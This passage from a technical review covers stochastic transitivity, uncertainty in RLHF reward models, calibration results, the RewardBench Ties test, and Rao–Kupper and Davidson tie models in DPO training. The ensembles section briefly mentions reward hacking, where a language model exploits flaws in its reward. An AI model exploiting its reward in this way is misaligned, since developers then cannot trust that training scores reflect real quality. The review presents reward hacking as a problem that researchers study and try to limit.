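If the errors are normally distributed and the agent draws them afresh at every query, it chooses x over y with probability Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / sd(x − y)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Requiring the gap to exceed k standard deviations is then the same as requiring the choice probability to exceed Φ(k), which is 84 per cent for k = 1 and 97.5 per cent for k = 1.96. For a reward model whose errors are fixed, we can read the same number as a degree of confidence that x is really better.

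He and Natenzon proved a general theorem about probabilities of this form. They consider all models in which the probability of choosing x over y is

F((u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y))

where u is a utility, d is a distance between options that satisfies the triangle inequality, and F is an increasing function that treats the two options symmetrically. They showed that the choice probabilities on a finite set have this form if and only if they are moderately transitive. One direction uses the same argument as the transitivity proof above. For the other, they construct a utility and a distance from any moderately transitive set of probabilities.

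They also showed that if d need not satisfy the triangle inequality, the models cover exactly the weakly transitive probabilities. The triangle inequality is therefore what separates the moderate condition from the weak one. In practice, estimates of uncertainty may violate it if each pair is estimated separately, from different data. Suppose the gaps between x and y and between y and z are both 1, each with an estimated standard deviation of 0.4, while the gap between x and z is 2, with an estimated standard deviation of 3. With k = 1, x beats y and y beats z, but x does not beat z. Estimating all the errors jointly avoids this.

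The moderate condition is much stricter than the weak one. He and Natenzon fix a ranking of the options and count the ways to order the choice probabilities from largest to smallest. The moderate condition allows two thirds of the orderings that the weak condition allows with three options, less than a quarter with four, and less than one in seventeen with five. But it is still too loose to help much with estimation. Shah and colleagues consider an experiment that compares each pair of n options once. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the best method can estimate all the probabilities with an average squared error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Under the moderate or weak condition, no method can do much better in the worst case than one that assumes nothing. An agent with correlated errors may therefore have a transitive preference order that is hard to recover from its choices.

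The table gives the order that each rule guarantees. The order in a particular case may be more regular.

| Rule for x ≻ y | Assumption about the errors | Guaranteed order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x has the higher score | Each option keeps one score, however wrong | Weak order |
| The score gap exceeds a fixed margin | Each option keeps one score, however wrong | Semiorder |
| The probability of choosing x exceeds q | Strong stochastic transitivity, as in the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models | Semiorder |
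| The probability of choosing x exceeds q | Moderate stochastic transitivity | Strict partial order |
| The probability of choosing x exceeds q | Weak stochastic transitivity | No cycles, but not always transitive |
| x's confidence interval lies wholly above y's | Intervals of any width | Interval order, or a semiorder if the widths are equal |
| x's rank spread lies wholly above y's | Intervals of any width | Interval order, but verdicts can change when other options join the list |
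| The gap exceeds k times its standard deviation | Any correlations, estimated jointly | Strict partial order |
| The gap exceeds k times its standard deviation | The same standard deviation for every gap | Semiorder |

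## Uncertainty in reward models

Some of the rules above compare a score gap with its uncertainty, but an ordinary reward model gives each response a single score with no margin of error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that training with the Bradley–Terry formula does not provide an uncertainty estimate. Developers have to estimate the uncertainty separately, usually by training several versions of the model and measuring how much their scores differ.

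### Where the error comes from

Human raters often disagree about which response is better, and a Bradley–Terry reward model can represent this disagreement without error. If 70 per cent of raters prefer x to y, the correct score gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward-model error, calls the variation between votes aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness that more data cannot remove. Error in the scores is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data.

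Disagreement still leads to error when there are few votes. If n raters compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefers x, the gap estimated from their votes has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)). When raters are evenly split, this is 0.2 for 100 votes and 0.02 for 10,000. When 95 per cent agree, it is 0.46 for 100 votes. For a given number of votes, the estimate is therefore most precise when the gap is small.

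Few pairs get 100 votes. A training set usually records one winner per pair, and the network has to generalise from similar pairs. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* notes that a pair on which 51 per cent of raters agree gets the same label as one on which 99 per cent agree. The paper attributes this to the Bradley–Terry loss and recommends the Brier score, which can use the percentages directly. But the information is lost when developers store only the winner. If they kept every vote, the Bradley–Terry loss could also distinguish the two pairs.

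*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) notes that reward models learn from far less data than language models do, typically hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. It also points to randomness in training. Two runs on the same data can start from different weights and process the examples in a different order, so they produce different scores. These differences tend to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. If the training pairs are mostly everyday chat, they provide little information about how to score an answer on tax law, so different runs may score it differently.

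Other errors are the same in every run. If the raters favoured long answers, every model trained on their votes will probably favour them too, and comparing the models will not reveal the mistake.

### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and the spread of their scores is used to estimate error. *RewardUQ* traces the method to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. It also cites a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, in which a language model exploits flaws in the reward.

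Training ten full reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers often share most of the network between them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses uncertainty to choose which responses to label, freezes a language model and trains several small networks, called heads, on top of it. Each head turns the language model's internal representation of a response into a score. The mean of the scores is the estimated reward, and their standard deviation is the estimated uncertainty. An extra term in training keeps each head near its random starting point, because otherwise the heads could all converge on the same solution and the standard deviation would shrink to zero.

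The average of several reward heads may have a smaller or larger error than the spread of their predictions suggests. If ten heads had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of only 0.63. But heads on a frozen language model share any error in its representation, which affects the average without adding to the spread.

Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over the scores that fit the data. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's representation z, and the method approximates the weights' distribution as normal with covariance matrix H⁻¹. The score then has a standard deviation of √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Each training comparison increases H, but only in the directions in which the two responses differed, so uncertainty stays high for responses with unfamiliar features.

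Gaussian processes, the subject of the tutorial by Benavoli and Azzimonti, can model scores without a weighted sum. The scores of any set of options start with a joint normal distribution, in which similar options usually have highly correlated scores. This also gives a distribution for every score gap, because a gap is one score minus another.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried asking language models for an interval directly. Their prompt asked for two numbers between 1 and 100 that bracket the aesthetic value of a text, with a wider range if people were likely to disagree. An interval like this describes how much people's opinions vary, so more training data would not necessarily narrow it.

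### Errors that cancel in comparisons

The uncertainty of a score gap depends on how the two errors are related:

Var(s(x) − s(y)) = Var(s(x)) + Var(s(y)) − 2 Cov(s(x), s(y))

The covariance is positive when a model that overrates x tends to overrate y too. Suppose three heads score two answers to the same prompt.

| Head | Answer x | Answer y | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
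| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

The variances of the two scores add up to 17.41, but the covariance term subtracts 17.40, so the variance of the gap is only 0.01. The answers look impossible to tell apart when their scores are judged separately, even though the gap puts x ahead by five standard deviations.

Large shared errors like these are common because reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If a head adds 3 to the score of every response to one prompt, it fits the data equally well. The training data don't determine this offset, so it can differ between heads.

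*ActiveUltraFeedback* and *RewardUQ* both address this by penalising the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls each pair's average towards zero. With perfect centring, x in the example would score 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and y would score −0.20, −0.25 and −0.30. Each would have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and their intervals would be well apart. In practice the penalty is weak, so some of the shared error may remain.

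The Bayesian method shows the same effect. Suppose one feature of the representation equals 1 for every answer to a prompt, and a second equals 1 for x and 0 for y. The training set contains 100 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 in the second feature and not at all in the first. With a typical prior (a variance of 100 for each weight) and every comparison counted equally, each score has a standard deviation of about 10, but the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Adding more comparisons of this kind, however many, would not reduce the scores' standard deviation much. The gap's uncertainty is easy to compute because it has the same formula as a score's, with the difference between the two representations in place of z.

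Statisticians have long worked with score differences for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, describes methods that give confidence intervals for these differences, and notes that their accuracy depends on how well the comparisons connect the options. Suppose raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, and the model has no features from which to generalise. The votes may show clearly that A beats B and C beats D, but they contain no information about how A or B compares with C or D. A confidence rule then produces a 2+2 pattern, so the preferences are not even an interval order.

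Suppose raters vote 100 times on A against B, 100 times on B against C, and so on along a chain, and each estimated gap is 0.3. The standard deviation of the estimated gap is about 0.2 for neighbours and 0.28 for options two steps apart, because errors in separate links partly cancel. At the usual level of 1.96 standard deviations, neighbours tie but options two steps apart do not, since their gap of 0.6 is 2.1 standard deviations. The three cups of tea show the same pattern. The threshold here comes from the votes and the confidence rule together, even though the score gaps have different amounts of error.

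### Turning an ensemble into preferences

#### One number per response

The simplest way to use an ensemble is to average its members' scores and rank responses by the average. A more cautious method uses the lowest score any member gives, and another subtracts a penalty from the average in proportion to the spread. All three reduce the ensemble to one number per response, so they produce a weak order with no threshold, though the choice of method may change which response comes first.

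Rules that combine an ensemble's scores into one can also rank pairs on which the members disagree. Suppose one member scores x, y, z and w at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another scores them at 2, 1, 4 and 3. The members agree only that x is better than y and z is better than w. The averages are 3 for x and z and 2 for y and w, so averaging also ranks x above w and z above y. Taking the lowest score or subtracting the spread from the average gives the same order here.

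The penalised score can rank x below y even when every ensemble member scores x higher, which cannot happen with the average or the lowest score. For example, if two members give x scores of 3 and 9 and both give y a score of 2, both rank x higher. But the average for x is 6 and the standard deviation is 4.2, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 1.8, which is below y's score of 2.

Using the lowest score has a different weakness. If one head scores every answer to a prompt much lower than the others do, as head 1 would in the table of three heads, it alone decides the ranking. Centring the scores helps with this too. Ensemble members may also use different scales, and then the one with the widest range dominates the average. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) puts its judges' scores on a common scale, fitted on separate data, before measuring disagreement. It also warns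 that the prompts with the most disagreement may simply be those that produce longer answers.

#### Votes

Another approach is to let x ≻ y only if every member scores x above y. This is the rule given earlier for a strict partial order, with one score per member. The resulting relation need not be a semiorder, even with only two members. The two members whose scores for x, y, z and w are given above produce a 2+2 pattern. A 3+1 pattern arises if one member ranks four options a, b, c, d and the other ranks them d, a, b, c. Then a ≻ b and b ≻ c, but d is not comparable to any of the three, because one member ranks it last and the other ranks it first.

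A unanimity rule leaves close pairs of responses unranked, and it leaves more of them unranked as the ensemble grows. Suppose the members' gaps between two responses are normally distributed around the true gap with standard deviation τ. For all the members to agree on the better response at least half the time, the true gap must be about 0.8τ with three members, 1.5τ with ten and 1.8τ with twenty. Adding members to make the average more accurate therefore also makes a unanimity rule rank fewer pairs.

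Requiring only nine votes out of ten avoids some of this reluctance but gives up transitivity. If nine members rank x above y and nine rank y above z, the two dissenters may be different members, so perhaps only eight rank x above z. With ten options, the majority rankings can even form a cycle. Suppose the first member ranks the options from 1 to 10, the second from 2 to 10 and then 1, and so on. Nine members then rank each option above the next, and nine rank option 10 above option 1.

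Simple majority voting can cycle with only three options, as it did with the three reward models in the previous section. If each model gives its top response 3, its second 2 and its last 1, each response averages 2, so ranking by the average would treat the responses as equal.

#### Margins and confidence

A fixed margin on an ensemble's average scores, as on any stored scores, gives a semiorder. *RewardUQ* instead puts an interval around each response's average and calls a prediction confident if the two intervals do not overlap, which gives an interval order. For its ensembles of heads, the intervals extend two standard deviations either way, so if each score has a standard deviation of σ, the gap between the averages has to exceed 4σ. That is 2.8 times the gap's standard deviation if the two scores' errors are independent, and 8.9 times if their correlation is 0.9. The rule can therefore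 fail to call a prediction confident even when the ensemble has measured the difference quite precisely.

The intervals are unlikely to have equal widths. *ActiveUltraFeedback* tested a method that picks the pair of responses whose preference probability is most uncertain. The method chose responses from smaller, older language models unusually often, probably because these models are erratic. Recent large models consistently scored close to the maximum, so the ensemble's estimates for them were less uncertain. The interval for one response from an erratic model could easily overlap the intervals for three responses from more reliable models that are clearly ranked among themselves, which would be a 3+1 pattern.

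The alternative is to compute the gap between two responses separately for each member and require the average gap to exceed k times the standard deviation of those gaps. This accounts for shared errors. The resulting preference is transitive, by the argument in the previous section, because all the standard deviations come from the same members. As before, equal error variances and equal correlations would make it a semiorder.

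But an ensemble only estimates these standard deviations. With ten members and normal errors, a typical estimate is off by about 24 per cent, so the rule can require different gaps for different pairs even if the true standard deviations are equal. If there is good reason to think they are equal, it is better to pool the estimates into a single margin, which guarantees a semiorder.

### Measurements of disagreement and calibration

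Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward heads on about 50,000 preference pairs, using a two-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google. They first trained the whole model with one head, then added nine more, froze the rest of the network and trained only the heads. They tested the heads on four sets of prompts from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 on every set, so the typical standard deviation was about 2.

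The training loss fell to 0.3 before the extra heads were added. If the score gap were the same for every training pair, that loss would correspond to a gap of about 1.05. With independent errors of 2 on each score, the error in the gap would be 2.8, and ten heads would all rank such a pair correctly only about 1 per cent of the time. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the error in the gap would be 0.9, and all ten heads would be right about 28 per cent of the time. The variance of single scores is therefore a poor guide to how often the heads will disagree.

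Banerjee and colleagues also found that the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores varied substantially between heads, so the heads were not just adding different constants. Their mathematical analysis, however, assumes that errors on different responses are independent, which ignores any cancellation. Because the heads shared one frozen network, the experiment also leaves out most of the variation that ten separate training runs would produce.

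#### Calibration

An estimate of uncertainty is useful only if it matches how often the model is wrong. *RewardUQ* tested three kinds of ensemble and a Bayesian method on RewardBench. The first ensemble had 20 heads on a frozen model, the second had eight lightweight modifications of the whole model, and the third came from switching off random parts of a single model 20 times. The tests used three training sets of roughly 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters.

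The first measure was expected calibration error. If a model gives a group of preferences an average probability of 80 per cent, but the labels agree with only 70 per cent of them, the error for that group is 0.1. The weighted average of these errors across groups was typically below 0.10 for all four methods. Smaller models mostly gave probabilities close to one half, which means most of their score gaps were close to zero. When these models were more certain, they tended to be slightly overconfident.

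A second measure checks the upper and lower limits that the intervals imply for each probability. Its error was typically below 0.04, though it jumped for the ensemble of heads on one 32-billion-parameter model. The measure penalises limits that exclude the observed frequency but not limits that are too wide, so a method that always gave limits of 0 and 100 per cent would score perfectly. A low error therefore does not show that a threshold based on these limits is the right size.

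*RewardUQ* therefore also scores methods on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the simplest version, if the intervals don't overlap for 40 per cent of the correctly ranked pairs and 20 per cent of the incorrectly ranked ones, the score is 0.2. The Bayesian method led in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one training set. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that used a frozen model did much better if that model had already been trained to predict rewards. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. A threshold set from one model's uncertainty may therefore be wrong for another, even if the training data stay the same.

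### Questions with several correct answers

Most tests of reward models check whether the better response gets the higher score, so they cannot show how a model treats equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 102 prompts, called Ties, to test this. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

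The Ties score has two parts. The first checks that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. The second checks that the margin between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose the correct answers score between 3.8 and 4.1 and the best wrong answer scores 2.0. The margin is 1.8 and the spread is 0.3, so the model passes both parts. If the correct answers scored between 3 and 6 instead, the margin would be 1.0 and the spread 3.0, so the model would pass only the first part.

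The second part in effect tests whether a suitable threshold exists. In the first case, any margin of at least 0.3 and less than 1.8 leaves the correct answers tied and ranks them all above the wrong ones. In the second case no margin can do this, because it would have to be at least 3.0 and also less than 1.0. But each prompt is tested separately, so a model could pass on both the first case and another prompt that needs a margin between 2 and 3, even though no single threshold would work for both. Without a threshold, even a model with a perfect score will usually prefer one colour to another.

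The best Ties score among the leading models that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025 was 90.6 out of 100. Models that scored well on other tests did not always score well on Ties. For example, a four-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, an AI developer, scored 96.6 on Focus, which tests whether answers stay on topic, but only 67.4 on Ties.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models from several starting points, on two sets of preference data and on both combined. The table gives the Ties score of the best model from each combination.

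| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trained a reward model five times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The Ties score had a standard deviation of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7 points out of 100. The standard deviations for the other five parts of the benchmark were between 0.019 and 0.036. When all five runs used the same seed, the Ties figure fell to 0.008, so almost all of the variation came from the seed rather than the hardware. If seeds matter as much in the experiments by Malik and colleagues, the five-point gain for Llama from adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data could easily be due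 to chance, but the 25-point gain for Qwen over its better single dataset probably isn't.

The Ties set's small size makes its score less stable, but if the results on its 102 prompts varied independently between seeds, the standard deviation could not exceed 0.05. Five runs are too few to be sure, but the higher figure suggests that a seed may shift many prompts in the same direction, perhaps by making a model spread its scores more widely in general. If so, a margin that works for one training run could be too small for the next, and engineers would need to set it again each time they retrain the model.

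Rounding also affects performance on Ties. *ActiveUltraFeedback* had a language-model judge grade responses from 1 to 5, and scored each response either by the most likely grade or by the average of the five grades weighted by their probabilities. The weighted average reached 0.833 on Ties, compared with 0.729 for the most likely grade. Weighted averages produce fewer exact ties, but they avoid the rounding distortions described earlier, which leaves more room for a threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones.

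## Ties in Bradley–Terry models

The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, but people who compare chatbots' answers often declare one. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the votes in three public datasets from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) were draws. Rao and Kupper extended the formula to cover ties in 1967, Davidson published another extension in 1970, and researchers still use both. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for example, fits them alongside the original formula to rank language models on reasoning problems.

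### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Rao and Kupper started from a rater with limited perception. In the Bradley–Terry model, we can imagine that the rater perceives the score gap d plus some random noise with a logistic distribution, and picks x whenever the total is above zero. Rao and Kupper added a threshold α. The rater picks x only if the perceived gap is above α, picks y only if it is below −α, and otherwise declares a tie. This shifts the logistic function σ by α:

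P(x wins) = σ(d − α)

P(y wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

If we write each option's strength as λ = exp(u) and set ν = exp(α), the probability that x beats y becomes λx / (λx + νλy). When α = 0, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom instead. For two options, it requires the odds of a win for x against a win for y to equal the ratio of their strengths, however often the two tie. The Rao–Kupper model violates this. At a gap of 2 the strengths have a ratio of 7.4, but with ν = 3 the Rao–Kupper model makes x about 16.5 times as likely to win as y. Davidson kept the axiom and added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. The three outcomes then have probabilities in these proportions:

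x wins : y wins : tie = λx : λy : 2ν√(λxλy)

Ties are again most common between equal options. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) assume that equal options tie half the time. This gives ν = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model (α = ln 3 ≈ 1.10) and ν = 1 in the Davidson model. The table compares the two models with these settings.

| Score gap | x wins, Rao–Kupper | Tie, Rao–Kupper | x wins, Davidson | Tie, Davidson |
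| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

When the gap d is large, the tie probability shrinks in proportion to exp(−d) in the Rao–Kupper model but only to exp(−d/2) in the Davidson model. Fitting the two models to the same votes also gives different gaps. If x wins 71 per cent of the time, ties 25 per cent and loses 4 per cent, the Rao–Kupper gap is about 2 and the Davidson gap is about 2.8. A threshold estimated with one model therefore can't be used directly in the other.

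The Davidson model can be derived without a threshold. With ν = 1, the probability that x wins is σ(d/2)², and the probability of a tie is 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2). Two independent Bradley–Terry votes, each based on half the gap, give the same probabilities if an option needs both votes to win and a split vote counts as a tie.

### From tie probabilities to a semiorder

Both models nevertheless produce a semiorder if we report the most probable of the three outcomes. In the Rao–Kupper model, a tie is more probable than a win for x when (ν² − 1) / (1 + ν exp(d)) > 1, or equivalently when exp(d) < (ν² − 2)/ν. With ν = 3, the gap d must be below ln(7/3), about 0.85. In the Davidson model, a tie is more probable than a win for x when 2ν√(λxλy) > λx, or equivalently when the gap is below 2 ln(2ν). With ν = 1, this threshold is 2 ln 2, about 1.39.

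In both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, x beats y in the most probable verdict exactly when its score exceeds y's by more than a fixed margin. In the Rao–Kupper model, this margin is not the same as the rater's threshold α, which is 1.10 here. The Davidson model also gives a semiorder, so finding one in an agent's most probable verdicts doesn't show that a threshold produced them.

A positive margin also requires ties to be common enough, which means ν must be above 2 in the Rao–Kupper model or above one half in the Davidson model. If two equal options tie less than a third of the time, each is more likely to win than to tie, and a tie is never the most probable outcome, whatever the gap. Reporting the most probable outcome then gives a weak order.

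Individual verdicts are much less orderly than the most probable verdicts. Suppose a rater compares three equally good responses in pairs, with independent noise and a 50 per cent chance of a tie in each comparison. About 22 per cent of the time the verdicts will not be transitive, usually because one response beats a second, the second beats the third, and the first and third tie. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry and Davidson models both fit a single score per option even when the underlying preferences conflict, which can distort the ranking.

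### Discarding ties or splitting them

The simplest way to handle ties in training data is to discard them. The Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses before one stage of training, and the Qwen2 team kept only the best and worst of several responses, as Chen and colleagues note. But a tie is evidence that two responses are close in value, and without that evidence the model may score them very differently.

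A common alternative counts each tie as half a win for each side. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) follows Chatbot Arena in splitting a tied comparison into two rows of data, with each side winning one row and each row weighted one half. This is the same as training with a label of 0.5, so the loss for a tied pair is smallest when the gap is zero.

Counting a tie as half a win is closely related to the Davidson model. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain that the model's estimates depend on the votes only through the total number of ties and each option's wins plus half its ties. If every pair of options is compared equally often, the Davidson scores rank the options in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

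Counting ties as half-wins can change the spacing between scores. Suppose votes follow the Davidson model with ν = 1, and we fit the Bradley–Terry model to them this way. The share of wins plus half the share of ties is exactly σ(d/2), so every fitted gap is half its true size. The correct margin for calling a tie also halves, from 1.39 to 0.69.

In the Rao–Kupper model, small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, consider raters who would like to declare a tie but have to choose, and who then choose at random. On average, this has the same effect as half-wins. They derive the gap that a Bradley–Terry model would learn:

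learned gap = d + ln[(2ν + (1 + ν²) exp(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν exp(−d))]

With ν = 3, a true gap of 0.4 becomes 0.30 and a gap of 2 becomes 1.61. The reduction is never more than 0.51, however large the gap.

This formula works for a single pair but not for three responses together. If x is 2 above y and y is 2 above z, the learned gap should be 1.61 for each of those pairs and 3.51 between x and z. The two smaller gaps add up to about 3.2, so no set of scores can produce all three, and a reward model could only approximate them.

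The bias also depends on raters choosing at random. In Rao and Kupper's account, a rater who declares a tie still perceives a small difference. If raters followed that perception when they had to choose, they would pick x with probability σ(d), and the Bradley–Terry model would recover the true gap. At a gap of 2, they would pick the better response in 69 per cent of the pairs they had called ties. Asking raters to choose after they declare a tie would therefore help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

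Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, defend labelling ties 0.5 on other grounds. They assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers x. If that share is 80 per cent, for example, raters might choose x 60 per cent of the time and declare a tie 40 per cent of the time, which gives an average label of 0.8. Under this assumption, a tie is a coarse vote, and counting it as one half introduces no bias. They also found that, for a fixed number of training examples, replacing some of the clear preferences with ties improved the reward model.

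### Training on ties directly

Developers can also replace the Bradley–Terry formula in the training loss with one of the tie models. Much of the work on this uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and a frozen reference model assign to the response, and β is a constant that controls how far training moves the model. Ordinary DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score.

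Chen and colleagues used the tie models instead. Their Rao–Kupper version has these losses:

Clear preference: −log σ(d − α)

Tie: −log σ(d − α) − log σ(−d − α) − log(ν² − 1)

For a clear preference, the loss keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training pulls them together whichever is higher. The Davidson version works similarly but pulls the scores of tied responses together less strongly.

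The experiments tested this on translation and summarisation. In the main translation experiment, a language model produced 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic quality measure, scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation marked as the winner, made the translations worse. Adding them to the Rao–Kupper or Davidson variant did not, and the trained model also stayed closer to the reference model at a similar level of quality.

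The researchers then labeled each new pair as a win or a tie, using the most probable outcome. This is the semiorder rule above. The table gives results for the Rao–Kupper classifier with β = 0.1.

| Training method | Clear pairs labelled correctly | Tied pairs labelled correctly | Gap on tied pairs, mean and standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
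| DPO, with tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, with tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The model trained without ties often showed a strong preference between two translations of almost equal quality. Training on ties brought most of these preference gaps below the classifier's margin of 0.85, but made the model somewhat worse at recognising clear preferences.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also trained models with the Rao–Kupper formula. They had two language models, Llama and Qwen, judge whether the two responses in each of more than 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama labeled only 847 pairs as ties and Qwen 3,553. Since so few ties would have had little effect, the researchers varied the share of ties in the training data. The advantage of the Rao–Kupper loss over ordinary DPO grew with that share, and was clear when the data contained only ties.

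The last comparison shows that ordinary DPO harms the model when it trains on arbitrary winners, but it doesn't show that the Rao–Kupper model learned anything useful from the ties. A model in DPO normally starts as a copy of the reference model, so every gap starts at zero, where the tie loss is already at its minimum. Training on ties alone should therefore leave the model unchanged.

In a separate experiment without tie labels, Liu, Ge and Zhu used their formula for the learned gap to correct the loss. With ν = 5, the correction raised a small model's accuracy on held-out preferences from 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 60 per cent. A larger model trained with the correction also won 54 to 56 per cent of its decided comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO.

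Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use the same Rao–Kupper losses but fix α at 0.5. This makes ν about 1.65, so two equal responses tie 24 per cent of the time. Because this is below one third, a tie is never the most probable outcome, and the most probable verdicts form a weak order. In their tests of preference accuracy, they counted a prediction as correct if the most probable outcome was a win for the better response. With this α, that is the same as checking that the gap was positive, so the tests can't show whether the model learned to recognise ties.

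Mistral and Llama models were trained on 20,000 pairs, 0 to 30 per cent of them ties, and GPT-4 Turbo graded their conversations on the MT Bench benchmark.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama, DPO | Llama, TODO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

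TODO's lead over DPO on Mistral is largest when the training data contains no ties, so it must come from the α in the loss for clear preferences, which requires a wider reward gap. Ties lowered Mistral's scores under both methods, but Llama's best result came with 20 per cent ties. The strongest evidence for using ties comes from a smaller test on human votes from Chatbot Arena. When 17 per cent of the training pairs were ties, TODO's accuracy on clear preferences rose from 76.8 to 78.5 per cent, while DPO's fell from 77.5 to 76.3 per cent.

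Most of the ties in these experiments came from labelling rules rather than from people who failed to see a difference. Chen and colleagues counted the closest pair for each sentence as a tie, however close it was. In their main dataset, Guo and colleagues counted two responses as tied if GPT-4 gave them the same quality score. Ties from equal scores are transitive, as with rounding, so this dataset has no threshold for a Rao–Kupper model to estimate. The experiments test whether the loss handles closely matched responses well, but provide little evidence about whether raters have thresholds.

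### Learned thresholds for graded preferences

Some datasets, such as HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, record how much better one response is than another. Human annotators rate each pair on a seven-point scale from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better), with 0 for about equal. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) divides the range of possible score gaps into seven intervals and learns the boundaries from the ratings, together with the reward model. The middle interval corresponds to a tie. With only three rating levels and boundaries at −α and α, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

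If the boundaries are symmetric around zero, choosing the verdict by the interval that contains the gap gives a semiorder at each level. One response is at least slightly better than another if the gap exceeds the first positive boundary, and significantly better if it exceeds the third. Unlike the car buyer's preferences described earlier, these semiorders all use the same scores. If the boundaries are asymmetric, the verdict can depend on the order of the responses. For example, if the middle interval runs from −0.5 to 1, a response that leads by 0.8 ties when it comes first but wins when it comes second.

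Afsharrad and colleagues compared their methods with three older ones, including one from Llama 2 that requires a larger, hand-chosen gap for stronger preferences. They used two datasets, three starting models and two benchmarks. The symmetric version with a probabilistic loss had the highest average score in seven of the twelve combinations, and usually did better than its asymmetric counterpart.

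Boundaries can also be added to reward models after training. On 448 held-out pairs, the best of these models predicted the exact rating 16 per cent of the time and came within one level 49 per cent of the time. Learning the rewards and boundaries together raised these figures to 30 and 73 per cent. A threshold chosen after training may therefore work less well than one learned with the rewards.

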